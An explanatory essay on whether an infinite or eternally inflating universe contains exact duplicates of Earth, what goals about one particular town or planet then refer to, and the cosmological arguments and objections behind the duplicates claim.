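# Exact duplicates of Earth in an infinite or recurring universe, and what goals about one person or planet then refer to

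## Duplicates, reference and goals about one particular thing

Some theories in modern cosmology imply that Earth has exact duplicates. If space is infinite and only a finite number of different things can happen in a region the size of the visible universe, then there is very probably another planet with the same coastlines, cities and people, and infinitely many more beyond it. The physicists Garriga and Vilenkin reached this conclusion from the theory of cosmic inflation in *Many worlds in one*. In some theories of time, the copies exist one after another instead of in different places. Most people care about particular things, such as a child, a town or this planet. If these have exact copies, it isn't obvious what goals about them refer to, or whether anyone should act differently on learning of the copies.

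Suppose a woman called Ruth lives in Harwick, a town on a rising river. She wants to save the town and has spent the week filling sandbags. One evening she reads an article about cosmology and learns that the universe probably contains infinitely many towns exactly like Harwick, each on a river exactly like hers. In each town, a woman called Ruth has spent the week filling sandbags and has just put down the same article. Vilenkin (2006) similarly told readers of *The Principle of Mediocrity* that their duplicates were reading copies of his article, on planets with all of Earth's "mountains, cities, trees, and butterflies". Which town does Ruth want to save?

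The answer "Harwick" may well be right, but the name doesn't settle much, because every one of these towns is called Harwick. "My town" doesn't help either, since every Ruth uses those words too. If she described the place more fully, down to the bakery with the broken sign and the crack in the third sluice gate, her description would still match all the other towns. If anything ties her goal to one town and no other, it must be something other than what the town is like.

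### Two ways of being the same

Part of the difficulty is that "the same" has two meanings. Someone who says "I have the same coin as you" means that two coins are alike, with the same metal, date and portrait. Someone who says "that's the same coin I dropped yesterday" means that there is only one coin. Philosophers call the first relation qualitative identity and the second numerical identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* entry explains that things are qualitatively identical when they share properties, so this relation comes in degrees (two poodles have more of it than a poodle and a Great Dane), while numerical identity holds only between a thing and itself. The practical test for numerical identity is counting, since two coins are still two however closely they match, and you can spend one and keep the other.

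A duplicate of a thing is a separate thing that matches it in every qualitative respect, to some stated tolerance. A tolerance is needed because even coins that look identical differ under a microscope. In *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, Schwitzgebel (2023) suggests a trillionth of the radius of a proton for every particle, which is far smaller than any difference a person could notice. He also argues that a duplicate of you would be somebody else. If a machine on a distant planet assembled a molecule-for-molecule copy of you while you went on living here, most people would deny that the copy was you. A copy that arose by chance, far away and with no special causal connection to you, seems to have no better claim to be you.

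Duplicates are alike in every qualitative respect, and a qualitative property is one that somebody could state without naming or pointing at any particular thing. In *Primitive Thisness and Primitive Identity*, Adams (1979) gives the example of owning the house at 1011 Rose Avenue, Ann Arbor, which is not a qualitative property because it involves that particular house. Being a homeowner is qualitative, even though it consists in a relation to a house, because it makes no difference which house. In the same way, "lives below a cracked sluice gate" is true of every Ruth, but "lives below *that* gate", said while pointing at it, is true of only one. So duplicates share all their qualitative properties but differ in properties that involve particular things. Without the restriction to qualitative properties, nothing could be a duplicate of anything, because each thing has a property that nothing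 else can have, as Harwick has the property of being Harwick.

Many philosophers use "duplicate" for things that share only their intrinsic properties, the ones a thing has regardless of its surroundings; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Haecceitism* (2015) entry follows that usage. If the other towns matched Ruth's only as far as the town limits, she could single out her own by mentioning the next valley. But she can't do that with the duplicates Garriga and Vilenkin describe, because their surroundings also match, out to the edge of what anyone in them can observe. The observable region is the part of the universe from which light has had time to reach an observer. For people on Earth, Schwitzgebel says it extends about 46.5 billion light-years in every direction. A duplicate of that whole region lies outside it, so Ruth can't see the other Harwicks or send them sandbags, and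 nothing that happens in them this week will reach her.

Regions that have matched up to now can also diverge later. Garriga and Vilenkin claim that infinitely many regions share our history up to the present, but that these regions need not have the same future. By next week some of the Harwicks will be dry and others under water, so they will no longer all be duplicates of one another.

### What a goal is about

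The referent of a word, a thought or a goal is the particular thing it is about. An indexical is a word such as "I", "here" or "this", whose referent depends on who uses it and where. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* entry, John and Mary both say "I am hungry". Mary has told us that she is hungry, but she hasn't told us anything about John. This would be so even if the two had been exact duplicates until recently. If John had eaten since they stopped matching, only one of them would be speaking truly.

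The word "I" always refers to the speaker, but "this" also requires the speaker to do something, such as point or have a certain object in mind. Philosophers disagree about which of these determines what "this" refers to.

A goal can now be either local or wide. A local goal is about one particular person, place or thing, while a wide goal is about every duplicate of that person, place or thing. Ruth has a local goal if she wants the town she is standing in to stay dry, and a wide goal if she wants every Harwick to stay dry.

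The clearest cases of local goals are in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, by the philosopher Joshua Knobe and the physicists Ken Olum and Alexander Vilenkin. In one, a father sees his daughter crying and runs to comfort her. He accepts the cosmology, so he believes that infinitely many girls exactly like her are crying for exactly the same reason. According to the paper, this won't make his act seem any less consequential to him, because he cared about his own daughter. In another, a woman wants to go jogging herself, and she isn't satisfied by someone of her exact type being out running. The paper contrasts both with a donor who gives money to a bird charity to increase the total number of goldfinches, with no particular goldfinch in mind. That isn't quite a wide goal in the sense just defined, since ordinary goldfinches aren't duplicates of each other, but it is awkward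 in the same way, because birds a trillion light-years away seem to count towards it as much as birds in the garden.

Three separate questions are easy to confuse here. Whether duplicates exist is a question for physics and cosmology, and the answer is uncertain. Garriga and Vilenkin describe their argument as plausible and "far from being a rigorous proof". Whether a goal still has a single referent if duplicates do exist is a question about language and thought, and it would be worth asking even if space turned out to be small. It is less trivial than it looks in the father's case. Ruth's brain matches the brains of the other Ruths particle for particle, so if their goals concern different towns, the difference can't lie inside their heads. Whether the existence of duplicates *should* change what a person cares about is a question for ethics.

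Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Ruth might become convinced that "save Harwick" has always referred only to her own town, and still conclude that it is parochial to care about one Harwick more than the rest. Or she might decide that special concern for her own town is proper, and then discover that her instructions to the flood committee, read literally, cover every town that fits their description.

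Knobe and colleagues hold that the effect of discovering duplicates depends on what kind of concern a person had to begin with. They are replying to an argument that goes roughly as follows: infinitely many people exactly like you will do the good thing and infinitely many won't, and nothing you do can change that, so why should it matter which you do? Applied to Ruth, the argument is that endless Harwicks will survive anyway, so she may as well go to bed. This assumes that her goal was for *some* town like Harwick to survive. If her goal was for this particular Harwick to survive, the others are irrelevant to it.

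The discovery does matter for some concerns. Vilenkin told the Tufts Journal that he would like to think our civilization is in some ways unique, but that in this picture it isn't. That is a reasonable concern, but it isn't Ruth's. Her worry would be the same if Harwick were the most typical town on the river.

### Pointing and describing

Someone whose goal is to "keep this planet habitable" can mean "this planet" in two ways. They may be pointing at the planet they are standing on, in which case the goal concerns that object, whatever it turns out to be like. Or they may be using the words as shorthand for a description, such as "the planet with these oceans, this atmosphere and eight billion people", in which case the goal concerns whatever fits the description.

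Donnellan (1966), in *Reference and Definite Descriptions*, showed that the same description can be used to pick out a particular thing or to mean whatever fits it. Suppose a speaker says "Bring me the book on the table" with a certain book in mind, and mentions the table only to help you find it. If that book is actually beside the table, you can still bring the book the speaker meant. Now suppose the speaker gives the same order because someone has said there is a book on a prized antique table, where nothing should ever be put. Only a book that was on the table will do, because the speaker had no particular book in mind. Most of Donnellan's cases involve descriptions that fit nothing. Duplicates raise the opposite problem, because a description fits more than one thing, but he agrees with Leonard Linsky that a speaker can succeed in referring there too. If two indistinguishable copies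 are on the table and the speaker wants the one she was reading, one of them is the right book, even if nobody can tell which.

The same contrast appears in unspoken desires. Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, observed that a person who wants a sloop may want a certain boat, or may want only "relief from slooplessness", in which case any sloop will do. Likewise, someone who wishes for a president may have a candidate in mind, or may only wish that the country had a presidential system.

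It helps to write the possible goals down. Let $e$ be Earth, let $D(x)$ mean that planet $x$ now fits the description, and let $H(x)$ mean that $x$ stays habitable. "Keep this planet habitable" could then ask for any of these:

- $H(e)$: this very planet stays habitable.
- $\exists x\,(D(x) \wedge H(x))$: at least one planet that fits the description stays habitable.
- $\forall x\,(D(x) \rightarrow H(x))$: every planet that fits the description stays habitable.

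The goal on the top line points to Earth, and the other two use a description. If Earth is the only planet that fits the description, the "at least one" and "every" versions both depend on Earth alone. All three goals then succeed or fail together, so someone who holds one of them has no occasion to find out which it is.

If Earth has even one duplicate, goals about "at least one" planet that fits Earth's description, "every" such planet, and the particular planet we point to can have different outcomes. If Earth dies and the duplicate survives, the "at least one" goal succeeds and the pointing goal fails. If Earth survives and the duplicate dies, the pointing goal succeeds and the "every" goal fails. The phrase "*the* planet that fits" fails to refer in both cases if Bertrand Russell's account, which Donnellan quotes, is right that such a phrase denotes something only if exactly one thing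 fits it. Knobe and colleagues hold that, when there are endlessly many duplicates, planets that are exactly alike at one time go on to have every history that physics allows. If so, some planet fitting the description will stay habitable and another will be ruined, whatever people here do. Of the three goals, only the pointing goal then depends on what happens on Earth.

None of this affects an agent's behaviour until the agent hears about the duplicates. A world model is an agent's representation of what exists and how those things behave. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls it an ontology and points out that an agent's goal may be specified in terms of the things its model contains, so replacing the model can leave the goal without a clear meaning. A week ago, Ruth's model had one Harwick in it. Her goal would have led her to fill the same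 sandbags whether it pointed at the town or described it, even if the universe was already full of other Harwicks. Now, because of an article about cosmology, her model has more than one town that fits her goal. The strength of the article's argument therefore matters a good deal.

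## The argument that infinite space repeats every history

The argument in Ruth's article has four premises:

- Space contains infinitely many separate regions as large as the one we can observe.
- Only finitely many histories can unfold in a region of that size. A history here is a specification of what each small cell of the region contains at successive moments.
- Our history has some chance $p$ of unfolding in any given region, and $p$ is above zero and the same everywhere.
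- The regions are independent, so knowing what happened in some of them tells you nothing about the others.

If all four premises are true, infinitely many other regions almost certainly share our history up to today. Judging whether space is infinite requires astronomical evidence and the theory of inflation, but we can judge the other three premises without settling that question.

### From one region to infinitely many

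Pick any distant region. The chance that it doesn't match ours is $1-p$. Because the regions are independent, the chance that none of $n$ regions matches is

$$(1-p)^n,$$

which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, however small $p$ is. Coins behave in the same way. Ten tosses have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing any particular sequence of heads and tails. If you make ten tosses, and do this 10,000 times, the chance that you never get your sequence is about 1 in 17,500. A match for the whole visible universe is far less likely than a match for ten coins, so you would have to search far more regions, but infinite space has as many as you need.

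This gives at least one match. To get infinitely many, we can sort the regions into infinitely many groups, each containing infinitely many regions. The chance that any given group has no match is zero. The chance that at least one group has no match is at most the sum of these zeros, which is also zero, so with probability one every group has a match.

An event with probability one can still fail to happen. A fair coin tossed forever could land heads every time, although the probability of this is zero. Knobe and colleagues accept that an infinite universe could likewise contain only finitely many regions with a given history, but they ignore this possibility because its probability is exactly zero. Aguirre and Tegmark (2010), in *Born in an Infinite Universe*, also note that an outcome the laws of physics allow could in principle occur in only one observable universe. So Ruth can't deduce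 from the premises that she has a duplicate, but she can be as confident of it as she is that an endless series of tosses will include a tail.

The argument relies on the chance of a match being the same in every region. If the chance were instead 1/4 in the nearest region, 1/9 in the next, 1/16 in the one after that, and so on, the chance of finding no match anywhere in infinite space would be exactly one half. The argument also relies on the regions being independent, because otherwise all the other regions might share a single history that isn't ours.

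Inflation gives physicists a reason to accept both premises. According to Aguirre and Tegmark, quantum fluctuations during inflation set the initial pattern of matter in each region. The same physics operated everywhere, so every region drew its pattern from the same probability distribution, and regions far enough apart had no causal contact at the time. Garriga and Vilenkin concede that neighbouring regions are slightly correlated, so they consider only regions that are far apart, of which there are still infinitely many. The argument does not need strict independence. Tegmark (2003), in *Parallel Universes*, requires only that correlations of every kind fade to nothing as the distance between places grows without limit.

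If there are only finitely many possible histories, an infinite space has more regions than histories, so *some* history must repeat. Our own might still occur only once, while every other region contained nothing but thin gas. Ruling this out requires our history to have a chance above zero. The premise of finitely many histories helps here too, because the histories with zero chance then have a combined chance of zero, and we can be practically sure that ours isn't among them. Most of the dispute about the argument is over the possibility that histories instead form a continuum, like the points on a line. Every history can then have zero chance even though one of them has to happen, and nothing need ever repeat.

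The reasoning applies to any history with a chance above zero, and under quantum mechanics almost every history has such a chance. Knobe and colleagues explain that the exceptions are histories that break an exact conservation law, such as conservation of energy or electric charge. Everything that could happen to Ruth will therefore happen to some duplicate of her.

Duplicates can be extremely rare even if there are infinitely many of them. Dividing the number of matching regions by the number of all regions is meaningless when both are infinite, so Knobe and colleagues take the ratio inside a large sphere and let the sphere grow. The ratio approaches the probability $p$. A traveller crossing space at random would pass an enormous number of other regions between one Harwick and the next.

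### Versions from before quantum cosmology

The idea is older than modern cosmology. In *Eternity by the Stars*, the French revolutionary Louis-Auguste Blanqui (1872) started from the discovery that starlight reveals the same chemical elements as are found on Earth. Chemists knew of 64 elements, and he allowed for a hundred. He reasoned that a hundred elements can form only a finite number of different solar systems, which he called "combination-types". Since infinite space contains infinitely many solar systems, he concluded that it must be filled with copies. Some copies include an Earth that matches ours in every person and grain of sand up to the present and then diverges. On other Earths, history diverged earlier, and the English lost the Battle of Waterloo.

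This argument has two gaps. First, a limited number of ingredients doesn't limit the number of arrangements. Two stones can be one metre apart, or 1.1 metres, or 1.11 metres, and so on without end. Second, even if the number of types were finite, not every type would have to repeat. Blanqui saw this second problem. He remarked that infinitely many solar systems could conceivably all be of one type, but he dismissed the possibility without much argument. His comparison of nature to someone who draws every lot from an urn suggests that he had something like the premise about chances in mind.

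Ellis and Brundrit gave the argument a basis in relativistic cosmology in *Life in the Infinite Universe* (1979). Two critics, Soler Gil and Alfonseca, set out its steps in *About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space* (2013). An infinite universe with matter spread evenly through it has infinitely many planets. The chance of DNA-based life on a planet is above zero, and Ellis and Brundrit assume that it stays above zero if conditions such as temperature change slightly. DNA molecules are limited in length, so only finitely many kinds of DNA-based creature are possible. Each kind therefore occurs infinitely often, and Ellis and Brundrit extend this reasoning to entire planets and their histories.

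The step about DNA does not show that Ruth has exact duplicates. Identical twins have the same DNA and lead different lives, so a limit on the number of genomes implies only that she has infinitely many genetic twins, most of whom live differently from her. Exact duplication requires a limit on the number of histories. Ellis and Brundrit worked with classical physics, which sets no such limit because positions and speeds vary continuously. Garriga and Vilenkin therefore credit them with showing only that some regions should have histories very similar to ours. They say that their own paper goes further by arguing that the number of histories is finite and that some regions therefore have histories identical to ours.

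### Counting histories with cells and bins

Garriga and Vilenkin count what can happen in an observable region from the time when the universe first became transparent to light until now. They divide this stretch of space and time into cells. They also divide the possible values of each physical quantity, such as the strength of the electromagnetic field, into ranges called bins. A history then says which bin the average value of each quantity falls into, for every cell. With three cells and one quantity that has two bins, there are $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ histories. In general, $N_c$ cells and $N_b$ bins give $N_b^{N_c}$ histories, so the number of histories $N_h$ satisfies

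$$\ln N_h \sim N_c \ln N_b.$$

In classical physics you could make the cells and bins as small as you liked, and the number of histories would grow without limit. Quantum mechanics prevents this because quantum alternatives can interfere, reinforcing or canceling each other as waves do. While they interfere, it makes no sense to say that one of them happened and the other didn't. Decoherence is the loss of this interference. Once two histories decohere, each has its own probability, and they are ordinary alternatives, like heads and tails.

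Knobe and colleagues illustrate this with a radioactive atom in a box. The atom decays by emitting an alpha particle, which crosses the box. You can describe a history by dividing the box into cells and listing which one the particle is in at each moment, but only if the cells are larger than the particle's quantum wavelength. With smaller cells, the different routes interfere and no longer count as separate possibilities.

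Garriga and Vilenkin state the condition precisely. A quantity $D(A,B)$ measures the interference between histories $A$ and $B$, and the two count as distinct if

$$|D(A,B)|^2 < \epsilon\,|D(A,A)\,D(B,B)|$$

for some number $\epsilon$ much smaller than one. Refining the cells and bins eventually breaks this condition. Before that point, a region of finite size and duration has finitely many cells, and if every quantity stays within a limited range, it has finitely many bins too.

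Dividing spacetime into the smallest cells anyone could propose gives an upper limit on their number. The Planck time, about $10^{-44}$ seconds, and the matching Planck length are the scales at which physicists expect ordinary notions of space and time to fail. The universe is roughly $10^{61}$ Planck times old. Raising this number to the fourth power, for three dimensions of space and one of time, gives about $10^{244}$ cells.

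The number of bins matters much less. A field's value and its rate of change obey an uncertainty relation, so specifying the value too finely makes its rate of change so uncertain that the value may leave the bin before the cell's time interval ends. This limits how narrow the bins can be, so $\ln N_h$ is at most about $10^{244}$. At that limit, the number of histories would have about $10^{243}$ digits, whereas the observable region contains about $10^{80}$ protons.

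This ceiling is probably far too high, because decoherence is likely to require much larger cells. Atom-sized cells, $10^{-8}$ centimetres across, are about $10^{25}$ Planck lengths wide. Dividing $10^{244}$ by $(10^{25})^4$ leaves $10^{144}$ cells. After allowing for the bins, Garriga and Vilenkin put $\ln N_h$ below $10^{150}$.

Gravity complicates the premise that physical quantities have a limited range. A region's finite energy normally limits them. But gravitational energy can be negative, so matter can become arbitrarily dense, as it does in a collapsing star, while the total energy stays the same. Garriga and Vilenkin therefore put all densities above the Planck density into a single bin. They argue that no human, and presumably no other observer, would notice the difference between histories that differ only in regions that dense.

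Garriga and Vilenkin also give an argument that doesn't depend on what observers notice. Work on black holes led 't Hooft and Susskind to conjecture that the entropy of a region can't exceed a quarter of the area of its boundary, measured in Planck units. The conjecture fails in some cases, including sufficiently large spheres in an expanding universe, and Bousso has proposed a version that may avoid these failures. Garriga and Vilenkin need only the weaker claim that a finite region's entropy has some upper limit, $\ln N$. The region then has at most $N$ independent quantum states, so there are finitely many mutually exclusive alternatives at any moment, and a finite number of time steps gives a finite number of histories. The argument's weakness is that it relies on a conjecture about quantum gravity, for which there is no complete theory.

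Other ways of telling histories apart give quite different numbers. Linde and Vanchurin (2009), in *How many universes are in the multiverse?*, counted the large-scale arrangements of matter that inflation could produce within an observable region, and got about $10^{10^{82}}$. They also estimated that a human brain, which absorbs about $10^{16}$ bits in a lifetime, could distinguish no more than $10^{10^{16}}$ universes. The argument works with any finite number, and the choice of number only changes how far away the duplicates are.

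### How far away the nearest copy is

If a region can have $N$ equally likely arrangements, you would expect to search about $N$ regions before finding one like your own. The volume searched grows as the cube of the distance, so the nearest copy is typically about $N^{1/3}$ region-widths away. Scientific American's *Parallel Universes* (2003) gives a toy example of two-dimensional universes with four places that can each hold a particle or be empty, which allows $2^4 = 16$ arrangements. In two dimensions the distance grows as the square root of the number of arrangements, so the nearest duplicate is about four universe-widths away.

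Tegmark does the same calculation for our observable region. He assumes that it is no hotter than $10^8$ degrees and asks how many protons could fit into it. Two protons can't occupy the same quantum state, so there is a limit, which he puts at about $10^{115}$. Each of these slots is either full or empty, so

$$N = 2^{10^{115}} \approx 10^{3\times 10^{114}}, \qquad N^{1/3} \approx 10^{10^{114}}.$$

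Tegmark rounds the distance up to $10^{10^{115}}$ metres. His original unit was the radius of the observable region, about $4 \times 10^{26}$ metres. Converting to metres adds only about 27 to an exponent of roughly $10^{115}$, so the choice of unit makes almost no difference.

The figure is rough. The Scientific American article, also by Tegmark, uses $10^{118}$ slots and therefore gets a distance of $10^{10^{118}}$ metres. It goes too far in claiming that beyond a box of this size universes must repeat, "including ours". A box with more than $N$ regions must contain *some* repeated arrangement, but it needn't be ours. If our arrangement has a $1/N$ chance of occurring in each region, there is still a 37% chance that a search of $N$ regions finds no copy.

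Smaller things have nearer copies, because fewer particles have to match. Tegmark estimates that the nearest copy of a single person is about $10^{10^{29}}$ metres away, and that the nearest sphere matching everything within 100 light-years of Earth is about $10^{10^{91}}$ metres away. People at the centre of that sphere will have the same experiences as we do for the next century, because nothing from outside it can reach them sooner. Tegmark repeated these figures in *Many Worlds in Context* (2009).

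Even the estimated distance to the nearest duplicate of a person is probably much too large. The calculation treats every arrangement of particles as equally likely, but planet formation and evolution make human beings much more likely than most other arrangements of the same atoms. Tegmark thinks there are at least $10^{20}$ habitable planets in our observable region alone.

So the nearest exact copy of Ruth probably doesn't live in an exact copy of our observable region, and her night sky may have different stars. If the description of Ruth's town included the constellations in Ruth's sky, the nearest matching town would be further away. Each new detail would increase the distance, up to Tegmark's largest distance.

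### Objections from infinity, chaos and gravity

Soler Gil and Alfonseca think the argument is speculation that popular writers present as established science. They reply to Ellis and Brundrit that some infinities are larger than others. An infinite universe has as many planets as there are whole numbers, but in classical physics a history is a continuous curve, and there are far more possible curves than whole numbers. Every planet could therefore have a different history.

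The objection holds for perfect matches. If you keep drawing random decimals between 0 and 1, each with infinitely many digits, you will almost certainly never draw the same one twice. But if two numbers count as the same when their first ten digits agree, there are only ten billion possible results, and each will turn up infinitely often in an endless series of draws. So the objection fails if histories only have to match within a fixed tolerance, provided that the quantities involved have a limited range. Ellis and Brundrit claimed only that similar histories recur, which is all that their classical physics could support.

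Soler Gil and Alfonseca try to show that even a history merely similar to Earth's has no chance of occurring elsewhere. They imagine a space in which each point is a possible configuration of the universe, and a tube of fixed width around Earth's history in that space. Other histories inside the tube count as almost equal to ours. Because the tube has a finite volume and the space has an infinite one, they conclude that the chance of another history falling inside the tube is zero.

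This calculation assumes that equal volumes in the space of possibilities are equally likely, but no probability distribution can be spread evenly over an infinite volume. The same assumption would imply that, if temperature had no upper limit, the chance of a planet being colder than a million degrees would be zero. The chance of a history depends instead on how likely various initial conditions are and how they evolve under the laws of physics.

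Their more interesting objection is based on chaos. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow quickly, so two nearly identical weather systems soon have nothing in common. They argue that the uncertainty principle forces any two histories to differ slightly at the start, and that chaos then drives them apart. PBS's *Are There Infinite Versions of You?* answers that two histories can start with differences small enough that they are still nearly identical after 13.5 billion years. That is a good answer in classical physics, where chaos makes a match rarer but not impossible.

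A close match between starting states isn't enough in quantum physics, because the deviation may have to be smaller than the uncertainty principle allows anyone to specify. But the principle only limits how sharply a *single* system can have both a position and a speed, so two systems can still be in the same quantum state. They may then behave alike by chance, though chaos makes this very improbable over billions of years. As long as the probability is above zero, infinite space will contain a case where it happens.

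Soler Gil and Alfonseca object that Garriga and Vilenkin's argument can't leave out gravity. Our planet orbits a black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, so what happens near black holes affects us, and every history began with a big bang in which densities may have been infinite. But the single bin for extreme densities ignores only what happens inside the extreme places. If a black hole changes a star's path, the star passes through different cells and the count registers a different history. The count begins long after the big bang, and any effect the big bang had on a region shows up in the region's state when the count starts. The ordinary cells can still turn out in only finitely many ways.

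They also object that the number of possible histories may grow without limit as the universe expands. It may, but the argument concerns histories up to now, and the number of those is finite. The same argument works for histories that run until next year, or for another billion years. Each extension makes $p$ smaller and the nearest match more distant, but $p$ stays above zero. The argument doesn't extend to a history with no end, because the number of cells is then infinite. So for any finite period, some regions will match ours throughout it, but there may be no region that matches ours forever.

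Soler Gil and Alfonseca add that the argument depends on many doubtful assumptions, all of which have to be true. Some of the assumptions they list aren't part of the argument. They say, for example, that it requires space itself to come in discrete units, but Garriga and Vilenkin's cells are a way of describing a region, like the squares on a map. They are right that nobody has shown that space is infinite and that the entropy limit is a conjecture.

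Another objection comes from thermodynamics. *Is the Quilted Multiverse Consistent with a Thermodynamic Arrow of Time?* (2016) suggests that only finitely many regions can stay in very similar states and remain consistent over long times, which might rule out an infinite number of them. If this is correct, the regions can't be fully independent, because the states of some would restrict the states of others that have never been in contact with them. Establishing that would take a strong argument, and the paper offers only a conjecture.

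### What "exact" means

When Garriga and Vilenkin call two histories identical, they mean that every quantity in every cell falls into the same bin in both. This coarse-grained match ignores differences too small to move a quantity into another bin, so their result is closer to Ellis and Brundrit's than the words "identical" and "similar" suggest. Garriga and Vilenkin add a physical reason for choosing a certain tolerance, which is that histories that differ by less than this interfere with each other and don't count as separate alternatives.

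It is easy to get the impression that quantum mechanics does more, and replaces the continuum of classical states with a finite list. *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future* puts it this way, claiming that the uncertainty principle leaves "no continuum of states". That is false even for one particle. Aguirre and Tegmark use the example of a particle's spin, which can be in the state

$$\psi = \alpha\,|{\downarrow}\rangle + \beta\,|{\uparrow}\rangle, \qquad |\alpha|^2 + |\beta|^2 = 1.$$

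There are only two independent states here, down and up, but $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can vary continuously, so there are infinitely many ways to combine the states. Similarly, you can describe any compass heading by how far it takes you along two independent directions, north and east, but there are infinitely many headings. An entropy limit restricts the number of independent states and still leaves infinitely many ways to combine them.

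A finite number of independent states does limit what anyone can learn. If two particles have nearly the same $\alpha$, no measurement can reliably tell them apart. Aguirre and Tegmark therefore treat the continuous value of $\alpha$ as giving more detail about the state than there is to distinguish, although they leave open exactly how.

One can also apply a tolerance to the quantum states. If a region has $N$ independent states, and two states count as the same when they differ by less than a small amount $\epsilon$, then the number of different states is roughly $(1/\epsilon)^{2N}$. This number is far larger than $N$, but it is finite for any $\epsilon$ above zero, so the argument for duplicates still works. Without a tolerance the argument may fail, for the same reason that random decimals with infinitely many digits never match one another.

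Schwitzgebel's tolerance of a trillionth of a proton's radius also makes more sense on this reading. That is about $10^{-27}$ metres, and the particles in a human body don't have positions that precise, so it is better to limit how much two bodies' quantum states may differ than how much their particles' positions may differ.

Ruth therefore has duplicates that match her to any precision she chooses, though perhaps none that match her perfectly. Nobody can measure the exact quantum state of a town, but if she could describe Harwick's state to a few more decimal places, she would exclude almost all of the other Harwicks and still have infinitely many left.

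## Whether space is infinite

The argument for duplicates requires infinitely many regions of space, and we cannot observe any beyond our own. The main reason to believe there are infinitely many is that a leading theory of the early universe implies that space goes on forever. Astronomers can also measure the shape of the space we see, which could in principle reveal that space as a whole is finite.

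### An infinite space inside a finite bubble

Inflation is the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast for a period, which ended when the energy behind the expansion turned into hot matter and radiation. According to eternal inflation, this expansion has ended here but always continues somewhere. Quantum fluctuations make it stop earlier in some places than in others, and the places where it hasn't stopped keep growing. Suppose the inflating volume grows twentyfold in a short time, and inflation then ends in half of it. The volume still inflating is ten times what it was. In general, if the volume grows by a factor $g$ while inflation ends in a fraction $f$ of it, the inflating volume changes by a factor of $g(1-f)$, and inflation lasts forever if this factor stays above one. Garriga and Vilenkin find that it does so in most models.

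In some versions of the theory, inflation ends inside a bubble whose wall then moves outwards at nearly the speed of light. The space inside can be infinite even though the bubble is a finite ball at every moment as timed from outside, because relativity allows more than one way of dividing spacetime into moments.

The effect appears even without gravity or cosmic expansion. Let the bubble start at a single point $O$, at time $T=0$ and position $X=0$, with matter flying outwards from there at every speed below that of light. For someone outside, a moment consists of all the events with the same $T$. For the matter inside, it is more natural to go by the time that each piece's own clock shows since the start. Moving clocks run slow, so the pieces nearest the wall take longest, by outside time, to reach a given reading $S$. With time in years and distance in light-years, the events at which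 the clocks read $S$ satisfy

$$T^2 - X^2 = S^2.$$

If $S$ is one year, the clocks at $X = 10$ read one year when $T$ is about 10.05, and those at $X = 1{,}000$ read one year when $T$ is about 1,000.0005. Some $T$ satisfies the equation however large $X$ is, so this inside moment has no edge. Its length from the centre is about 3 light-years out to $X = 10$ and 7.6 light-years out to $X = 1{,}000$, and the length grows without limit as $X$ increases. The inside moment is infinite because it extends into the outside's endless future.

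Garriga and Vilenkin make the same choice for a region where inflation has ended. They define a moment as all the places with the same density, which is roughly what cosmologists do when they say that the universe is 13.8 billion years old. Each moment is then infinite in space, and all the regions develop together. A distant Ruth reads her article when the universe around her is as old and as dense as it is around our Ruth, though by an outside clock she may read it trillions of years later.

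### Whether the infinity is ever reached

George Ellis, who had argued in 1979 that an infinite universe repeats itself, later rejected this route to an infinite universe. Ellis and Stoeger (2008), in *A note on infinities in eternal inflation*, object that the infinite moment depends on the bubble's starting at a single point. Quantum processes happen in volumes, so a real bubble starts with some width. Let $P$ be another point in the initial bubble, a small distance $\epsilon$ from $O$. A clock that travels from $P$ to a place on the inside moment, on the same side as $P$, shows a time $\tau$ given by

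$$\tau^2 = S^2 - \epsilon^2 + 2\epsilon X.$$

This time increases without limit as $X$ does. If $S$ is one year and $P$ is a thousandth of a light-year from $O$, the clock shows 1.7 years when it reaches $X = 1{,}000$ and about 45 years when it reaches $X = 1{,}000{,}000$. So the parts of the inside moment are all the same age measured from $O$, but not measured from $P$. Ellis and Stoeger conclude that a process that depends on the whole initial bubble keeps spreading to further places and never finishes. On their view, the size of the bubble and the number of bubbles are both finite at every time. They also think that spacetime grows as events happen, so the infinite future doesn't exist yet and can't be counted.

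Garriga and Vilenkin can reply that they define a moment by equal density, not by equal age measured from every part of the initial bubble. A surface of equal density can be infinite even if the bubble started with some width. They already accept that whether distant histories are simultaneous depends on the choice of time coordinate, and relativity doesn't make the one used outside the bubble the correct one.

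The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ellis and Stoeger accept that the number of civilizations may grow without limit; they deny only that it is infinite at any given time. If they are right, Ruth may have no duplicates yet by the outside clock, but she will eventually have more than any given number. Someone who wants every Harwick to stay dry presumably cares about future Harwicks too. The objection therefore matters mainly to people who believe both that the future doesn't exist yet and that one way of dividing spacetime into moments is the real one.

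### The measured curvature of space

Space can curve in two ways. In a closed space, the three-dimensional counterpart of a sphere's surface, the angles of a large triangle add up to more than 180 degrees. In an open space, which resembles a saddle, they add up to less. The curvature parameter $\Omega_k$ is zero for flat space, negative for closed space and positive for open space. If space is closed and has the same curvature everywhere, it is finite.

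Astronomers measure curvature with the cosmic microwave background, the light released when the universe first became transparent. They know the physical size of the hot and cold patches in it, and curvature changes how large the patches look. A different density of matter can have the same effect, so astronomers also use lensing, the slight distortion of the background light by the gravity of matter along its path. Sound waves in the early universe also left an excess of galaxy pairs about 490 million light-years apart, and astronomers use that distance as a ruler.

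Calabrese, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *The Atacama Cosmology Telescope*, combined that telescope's data with data from the Planck satellite, lensing measurements and a galaxy survey by the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI). They found

$$\Omega_k = 0.0019 \pm 0.0015,$$

which is consistent with flat space. They also worked out how gentle any curvature must be. Just as a larger ball has a flatter surface, a larger radius of curvature means flatter space. With 95% confidence, the radius is more than 105 gigaparsecs (343 billion light-years) if space is closed, and more than 66 gigaparsecs (215 billion light-years) if it is open. A closed universe at this limit would have about 1,900 times the volume of the observable region.

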